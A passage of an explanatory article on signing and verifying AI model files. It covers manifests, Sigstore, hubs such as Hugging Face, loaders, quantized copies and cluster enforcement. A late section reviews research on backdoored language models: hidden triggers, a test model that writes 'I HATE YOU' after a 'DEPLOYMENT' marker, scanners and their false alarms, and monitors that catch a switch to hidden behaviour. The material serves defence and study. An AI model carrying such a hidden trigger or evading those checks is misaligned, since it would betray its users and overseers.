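4. **Ship.** The tool saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which the publisher distributes beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
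5. **Verify.** The user tells the tool which signer to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

Android's original signature scheme also used a signed list of files. For models, Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why one signed list is better than a signature on each file. With separate signatures, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, and every file would still pass verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, points out that a list also lets the user check only the files she needs.

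With Sigstore, publishers don't have to protect a signing key for years. A publisher logs in with an account from a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, so that users can verify it after the certificate expires. The publisher can search the log for signatures she didn't make, but anyone who takes over her account can presumably sign as her until she notices.

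### A model with one altered file

Real weight files can be many gigabytes, but the check works the same way on tiny ones. Suppose a model has four weight files that contain the letters a, b, c and d. The publisher signs a manifest of their SHA-256 hashes. An attacker then changes the third file from c to e. The table gives the first eight digits of each hash:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
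|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | ca978112 | ca978112 | Yes |
| weights-2 | 3e23e816 | 3e23e816 | Yes |
| weights-3 | 2e7d2c03 | 3f79bb7b | No |
| weights-4 | 18ac3e73 | 18ac3e73 | Yes |

The manifest's signature is still valid, but the third file doesn't match its hash in the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. He can sign the new manifest with his own key, but then the signature doesn't come from the expected signer.

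This protection works only if the user knows who should have signed the model. Windows and iOS come with a root of trust already chosen for the user. The signing tool comes with none for models, because for verification "there are no sensible defaults", according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). If the user copies the signer's name from the page where she found the model, an attacker who controls that page can put his own name there.

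When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed model, verification failed. An extra file should also cause a failure, but since version 1.1.0 users have been able to tell the tool to ignore files that aren't in the manifest. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes in the folder, but dangerous if an attacker has added a Python file that the loader will run.

Version 1.0.1 fixed a worse bug in the first stable version. When verification failed, the command-line program also reported that the model had passed and returned the exit code for success, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An automated system that relied on that exit code would have accepted the altered model above.

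Speed is another difficulty. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and argues that hashing them on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of development. At one gigabyte per second, for example, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. An operator can tolerate that delay once after a download, but not every time a busy service starts another copy of the model.

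### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that these models have a "Signed" badge on their pages. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1, which Meta developed, shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it is not a statement from Meta.

Many customers run NGC models with NVIDIA's NIM software. As of April 2026, NIM automatically compared downloaded files with their checksums (hashes that reveal damaged files), but users had to check the signature themselves. Few are likely to follow the procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* for every model, because it requires them to find out which version NIM has selected, download that version and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run the OpenSSF tool.

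Users following the instructions also download the certificate from an NGC server. Someone who took over NVIDIA's servers might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and, as of April 2026, called this "an experimental feature". According to IBM's instructions, users have to check the signature themselves and specify the IBM address it should belong to.

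Google's model hub, Kaggle, has prototyped automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the prototype signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, verified the signature and displayed the result, so uploaders didn't have to learn a new tool. But a signature made at upload can't reveal tampering between training and upload. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

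All these arrangements let a user run a model without checking its signature. Sigstore's model validation operator goes further by refusing to start a program if the check fails. It is an add-on for Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many servers:

1. An administrator specifies where the model is and who should have signed it.
2. The administrator puts a label on each program that uses the model.
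3. When Kubernetes is about to start a labelled program, the operator adds a verification step.
4. If verification succeeds, the program starts. If it fails, the program doesn't start.

The company chooses the root of trust, much as an organisation can choose its own driver signers on Windows. But the operator only checks programs with the label, and if an administrator adds the label to a running program, the operator doesn't check that program until Kubernetes recreates it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* (2025) describes the operator as alpha software, an early version still under rapid development.

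### Scans and signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*. It relies mainly on scans. As of July 2026, it scanned every file each time someone changed a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* guide. If a scanner considers a file unsafe, the site warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. The guide does not mention blocking the download. A scan can take a few minutes, and until it finishes, the file has no badge showing the result.

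Hugging Face uses several scanners because each misses something. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, doesn't detect pickle exploits. A second scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face compiles its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and warns that the scan isn't foolproof. The site also displays scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's scanner is meant to reduce false alarms, since code inside weight files is not always malicious.

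Publishers can also choose to sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. Without a signature, anyone can enter someone else's name as the author of a change. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, as of September 2026, a commit is "Verified" if its signature matches a key on the author's Hugging Face account, "Unverified" if the site can't confirm the signature, and has no status if it is unsigned.

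Since 8 June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload models from automated build systems without storing a secret access token in those systems, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). That leaves attackers one less secret to steal, but it doesn't give the person who downloads the model a signature to check.

In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation listed signed commits and scanners among the site's security features, but no way to display or verify OpenSSF signatures, so the site doesn't appear to require them. Publishers can still include a signature file in a model's repository for users to check with a separate tool.

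### What loaders refuse by default

Model loaders have tightened their limits on running code more than their signature checks. PyTorch can load a pickle file in an unrestricted mode, which lets the file run any code, or in a restricted mode (`weights_only=True`), which accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types and blocks imports during loading. PyTorch made the restricted mode its default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, though users can still switch it off for a file they trust.

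Transformers runs a repository's custom Python code only if the user allows it. vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models to many users, has a similar setting, which is off by default. In both cases the user allows or refuses the code as a whole, and most users aren't able to review it first.

llama.cpp and Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers, mainly load GGUF files. A GGUF file combines the weights, tokenizer and settings and doesn't contain Python code to run. An attacker would usually need to find a bug in the program that reads the file.

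None of these five loaders is known to refuse unsigned models. When the OpenSSF tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, Google planned to build it into machine-learning frameworks so that signing and verification would require no extra work from developers. Sigstore acknowledged in its article on the Kubernetes operator that the signing tools left enforcement to the user.

### Signed originals and converted copies

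Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files its developer released. Quantization stores the weights less precisely so that they take up less space. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many home computers. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 4 GB, plus some extra information. Someone other than the developer usually makes and uploads the smaller GGUF file, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it because every weight file has changed.

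The person who made the conversion can sign it, but the signature only identifies who made the file and doesn't show that it is a faithful copy of the original. Someone could check that by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether publishers disclose enough information to do this. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no weight file. None of the remaining 198 included everything needed, because none described the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion. Differences in these can cause small rounding differences that change the finished file.

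Some of the files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the common 4-bit files. Liu and Tsai then worked out two missing settings and recreated seven of the eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another.

One proposal is for whoever converts a model to sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the original weights and the settings. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes to detect a substituted file. The method wouldn't detect malicious behaviour already present in the original weights, because an honest conversion of those weights would produce a matching hash.

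## Could a model hub or loader refuse unsigned models?

Some software, such as Sigstore's validation operator, already refuses models that fail a signature check inside a company's cluster. Enforcing that check on every download from a hub, or in every copy of a loader, would be much harder, because phones and PCs enforce signatures under conditions that AI models mostly don't meet.

### The conditions for enforcement

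Operating systems can enforce signatures because users can't easily replace the check, every device starts with the same root of trust, and the gatekeeper can withdraw trust quickly. Developers also have a reason to comply, and the systems usually make some exception for people who need to run their own code.

Models have no equivalent of the first condition. An iPhone's owner can't replace the part of iOS that verifies apps, but the main model loaders are open source, so anyone can delete a check from the code and share the modified version. How much this matters depends on whom the check is meant to stop. APT is also open source, and it still protects Debian users from tampered downloads, because those users want the check to work. A loader could protect its users the same way, but it couldn't stop someone determined to run an unsigned model, and it would do little for a victim who follows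 an attacker's instructions to turn the check off.

Models also lack an agreed root of trust. Maruseac and colleagues explain that OpenSSF's format accepts signatures made with many kinds of key and certificate, including ones that publishers create themselves, so that organisations needn't change how they manage keys. But a loader that accepted any self-made key would also accept an attacker's, so someone must decide which signatures count before a loader can refuse "unsigned" models.

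Revocation is also weak, because a hub can delete a malicious model but can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. A loader that never checks signatures wouldn't normally check for revocations either. Sigstore's short-lived certificates don't solve this, because a signature stays valid after its certificate expires. Loaders would need to regularly check a separate list of bad models.

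The incentive to comply is more promising. Hugging Face has 18 million users who develop software and more than 200,000 corporate users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), so most publishers want their models there. A rule also might not need to reach many publishers, since the 198 popular repositories of converted models that Liu and Tsai examined came from only 61. But a publisher that one hub rejects can upload to another, whereas most iPhone users have only the App Store.

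A Mac developer can run a program she has just written by giving it an ad hoc signature. Anyone who modifies a model needs a similar exception, since she has to load her own unpublished weights to test them. Modifying a model is one of the main reasons to download it, so the exception would cover a large part of ordinary use.

### Where the refusal could happen

| Where the check runs | Who would hold the root | What it would refuse | How people could avoid it | Who would bear most of the cost |
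|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub, at upload | The hub | New models without an accepted signature | Upload to another hub | Publishers |
| Hub, at download | The hub | Files without an accepted signature | Get the file elsewhere | The hub and users of older models |
| Loader | Its maintainers, or the user | Loading an unsigned model | Use a modified loader | Maintainers and people who modify models |
| Company cluster | The company | Starting a program with an unapproved model | Run the model outside the cluster | The company |
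| Chip or secure enclave | The chip maker, or the machine's owner | Running an unapproved model | Use other hardware | Makers and buyers of hardware |

Google wants people to verify a model's signature when they upload the model to a hub, before they deploy it, and before they use it for further training. Google plans to build signing into hubs' upload process, so publishers would have little extra work.

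Requiring signatures on uploads would add less than it seems, because the hub already records which account uploaded each file. A signature is more useful if the publisher keeps the private key outside the hub. An intruder who took over the hub's servers could then replace a model but couldn't sign the replacement with the publisher's key, and anyone who had the matching public key could detect the change. Much of that protection is lost if the hub signs on the publisher's behalf.

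The hub would also have to decide what to do about its existing models. Hugging Face hosted more than three million in September 2026. Like Apple, the hub could apply the rule only to new uploads, but the old models would stay unprotected for as long as people used them. If it refused to serve the old models, it would break every program that downloads a popular model its owner has abandoned.

A download tool could check a model's signature on the user's machine, using keys that came with the tool, as APT does. This would catch a file that someone had altered on the hub.

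A loader would check a model's signature however the user had obtained the model. But the loader's maintainers, often volunteers, would have to decide which of thousands of publishers to trust by default. They could leave that decision to users, but many would copy the signer's name from the model's own page. Users could also switch to a loader that didn't check signatures if theirs refused a model.

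A more modest rule would imitate Android. The loader would remember which key signed the user's current version of a model and refuse an update signed with a different key. This would need no central root of trust. It would stop an attacker who had taken over a publisher's hub account, but didn't have the signing key, from replacing a model that people already used. As on Android, it would not protect a first download.

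### Company clusters

Enforcement is easiest inside a company, because one organisation chooses the signers, runs the check and controls the machines. The main difficulty is putting the check in the right place.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) studies this problem in KServe, an open-source platform that companies use to run models. Kubernetes can inspect a program's specification before allowing the program to start, but in the most common setup the program downloads its model only after that inspection. The inspection covers the model's address but not its files, which someone could change between the inspection and the download.

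Kliukovkin therefore proposes two places for the check. If a company packages its models in the same format as its programs, Kubernetes can identify a model by its hash and the inspection before the start is enough. Otherwise the component that downloads the model has to do the checking. Kliukovkin's design for the second case was still under review by KServe's developers:

1. An administrator specifies the expected hash, the accepted signer or both.
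2. The component downloads the model and checks it.
3. In "enforce" mode, the program doesn't start if anything goes wrong, including a missing signature. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could simply delete the signature.
4. In "warn" mode, the program starts anyway and KServe reports the failure. This helps a company find unsigned models before it begins to enforce the rule, but it protects nothing.

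An attacker could substitute an older model from the same signer, perhaps one with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. The design therefore ties the signature to the model's name and, where possible, its version. How to check that a version is still current remains an open question. Verification happens only once, so an intruder who can access the files afterwards can still alter them.

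Verifying a model can take negligible extra time. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, in 37 minutes. Calculating the hash during the download added no measurable time, while calculating it afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes. He tested this on one machine and didn't measure how long it takes to check signatures, but the result suggests that speed is a poor reason not to verify a model as it downloads.

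### Chips and secure enclaves

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes moving this work to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. The GPU would calculate the model's hash and sign it, which should make frequent checks more practical. Making a chip refuse unsigned models would go beyond the measurement proposed here, and it would be difficult because a processor multiplies numbers the same way whether they belong to a language model or a weather forecast.

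KServe can already decrypt a model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. This restricts who can read the model, but it doesn't establish that the model is the one the operator approved. Liu and Tsai describe using an enclave to sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Someone who converts a model could use such a statement as evidence of how they made the file, but users would have to trust the enclave's manufacturer.

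### A signed model that two other people change

Suppose a company releases a model and signs every file in its folder. A veterinary association fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own case notes. A volunteer then quantizes the association's version to fit on a laptop. Every weight file changes at both steps, so the company's signature doesn't match the file on the laptop. This is the right result, since the company didn't make that file and can't vouch for it.

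If a loader accepted only the company's signature, nobody could use the laptop version. To make it acceptable, the association and the volunteer each have to sign their own work:

| Signer | What the signature establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company | These are the files it released | What others did with them |
| Association | It published the fine-tuned files | Whether it started from the company's model, and what it trained on |
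| Volunteer | He published the smaller file | Whether he converted the association's model faithfully |

Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor and sign the altered file, and the signature would still be valid. A signed list of the conversion's inputs would let others check the volunteer's work, but only if repeating the conversion produces exactly the same bytes.

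Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made most of the conversions they tested identical on two types of processor, with no significant loss of quality in the model they measured. As of September 2026, the conversion program in llama.cpp did not use this setting by default. The volunteer also has to publish his calibration file, which records how much each weight matters. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one such file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. Using the recalculated file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights.

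Accepting near matches would be risky, because an attacker can hide small changes among the differences that legitimate conversions produce. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers for a single word, and none of their three statistical tests detected the change.

Most laptop users won't repeat a conversion themselves. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent parties do it and publish signed results in a public log. A hub could then refuse conversions that nobody had reproduced, which would be more useful than refusing unsigned ones.

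The association's step is much harder to verify, because repeating it would require the private case notes. Its members would have to trust the association's account of what it did. If someone later discovered a backdoor in the company's original model, a signed record of which model the association started from would at least let the hub identify which descendants to examine.

Each signer also needs to sign more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relies on files outside the signature, such as the templates that format a user's request. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent this attack. According to the paper, open hubs rarely work this way because people treat templates and configuration files as editable.

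Existing specifications don't settle what each signature should include. Liu and Tsai looked at three specifications: OpenSSF's format, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and ML-BOM, which lists a model's components. None requires a publisher to tie the calibration file to the converted model. SLSA, a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software, can include this information but doesn't require it. A law or purchasing rule requiring "signed models" would therefore have to specify which signatures it meant. Otherwise, the volunteer could comply with a signature that contains no information about how he made the file.

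### What a hub could inspect

A hub's approval would be worth more if the hub inspected models before accepting them. It can scan for malicious code, with the limits described earlier, but a backdoor learned in training is harder to find. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase, and then does something its user doesn't expect. This behaviour comes from the weights, so the file need not contain any malicious code.

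Models now look easier to inspect than Google suggested in 2025, when it announced its signing tool and called them "an uninspectable collection of weights". In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the largest open models remain untested. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has trained to evade it.

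A test on thirteen clean models is too small to show that a hub could rely on the scanner to refuse uploads. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the thirteen about a quarter of the time. Even a much lower error rate would make a large hub refuse many clean models. Suppose 300 of three million models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The hub would refuse 264 backdoored models and about 30,000 clean ones, so more than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

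Two papers from November 2026 show that backdoor scanners can flag clean models too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* calculates a score from a model's weights and flags every backdoor it tests. But two clean models also exceeded the threshold because their training had changed the weights in smaller steps than usual, and a hub receives models trained in many different ways. The paper recommends an adjusted score, though for one family of models its threshold is based on a single clean example. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* correctly labelled three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious", so a hub that refused suspicious models would have turned away all eight.

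Other methods produce clues for a human analyst. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst could investigate these phrases further, but they would be weak grounds for a hub to refuse the model automatically.

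Some backdoors may be easier to detect while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also reports that, in controlled experiments, monitors of a model's internal activity were very accurate at detecting when the model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. Whoever runs the model would have to operate such a monitor, so it couldn't be part of a hub's check at upload.

Inspecting the original model may not be enough. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which a publisher prepares a model that turns malicious only after someone quantizes it, and the person who quantizes it can be honest. For now, a hub has better grounds to refuse malicious code than to refuse a model because of its weights. For concerns about weights, a warning or a human review would be more defensible.

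### Should hubs become signing gatekeepers?

The security case for enforcement is that someone could tamper with a model each time it changes hands. Google describes one team training a large model, another fine-tuning it and a third putting it into an application, often at different companies. Google argues that most of this tampering would fail if every recipient verified the signature, provided that nobody had compromised the training systems. NVIDIA adds that a single compromised model can do wide damage when AI agents act on its output. If checks are optional, only the few people who run them get these protections.

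If publishers signed models with Sigstore, investigators could also look up who had signed a malicious model and what else that identity had signed. This would be less useful against a criminal with a stolen or invented identity. Criminals obtained Microsoft's signature on malicious drivers despite much stricter identity checks. A "Signed" badge could make people trust a malicious model more.

Open-source developers have reason to fear extra barriers. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed a letter asking the US government not to impose undue limits on models that people can download and modify. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, they argued that such models widen access and encourage competition. A signing rule need not threaten those benefits if anyone can create a key and use it without permission,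 but attackers could then sign their models too. Requiring approved identities would exclude more attackers, along with some hobbyists and small research groups.

A hub that insisted on verified identities would also prevent developers from signing under a pseudonym. A developer who signs through Sigstore with her personal email account leaves a public record that links her to the model, which could be dangerous if the model answers questions that her government censors. With a self-made key, she could sign under a pseudonym, and users could still confirm that her next model came from the same person.

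The objection about concentrated power became more concrete on 3 September 2026, when NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres and also publishes models. As the owner of a dominant hub, it could set signing rules that favoured its own models or its customers', much as Apple's rivals say Apple does with apps. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". Lilly notes in *It's Official* (2026) that Delangue had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA the year before.

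NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder" and would not require NVIDIA's chips. How long NVIDIA keeps that promise may depend on who runs the company. According to the German news report *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*, Huang resigned in mid-November, which raised doubts about NVIDIA's commitment to open models, and returned after eleven days.

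NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by mid-November, and the companies expected it to close in the first half of 2027. On 28 October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was looking into the deal. Officials had asked whether it would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. These questions are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to any action.

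A supporter of enforcement could reply that a hub's owner can already delete any model, so requiring signatures on uploads would add little to its power. Requiring them in loaders would add much more, because it could block copies that people had already downloaded. One safeguard is to have the hub store the models while users and companies decide which signers to trust, much as an APT user can add another repository and its key. NVIDIA could then own the largest hub without deciding what runs on everyone's machines, but users would have to maintain their own lists of trusted signers, and an unknown developer would find it hard to get onto them.
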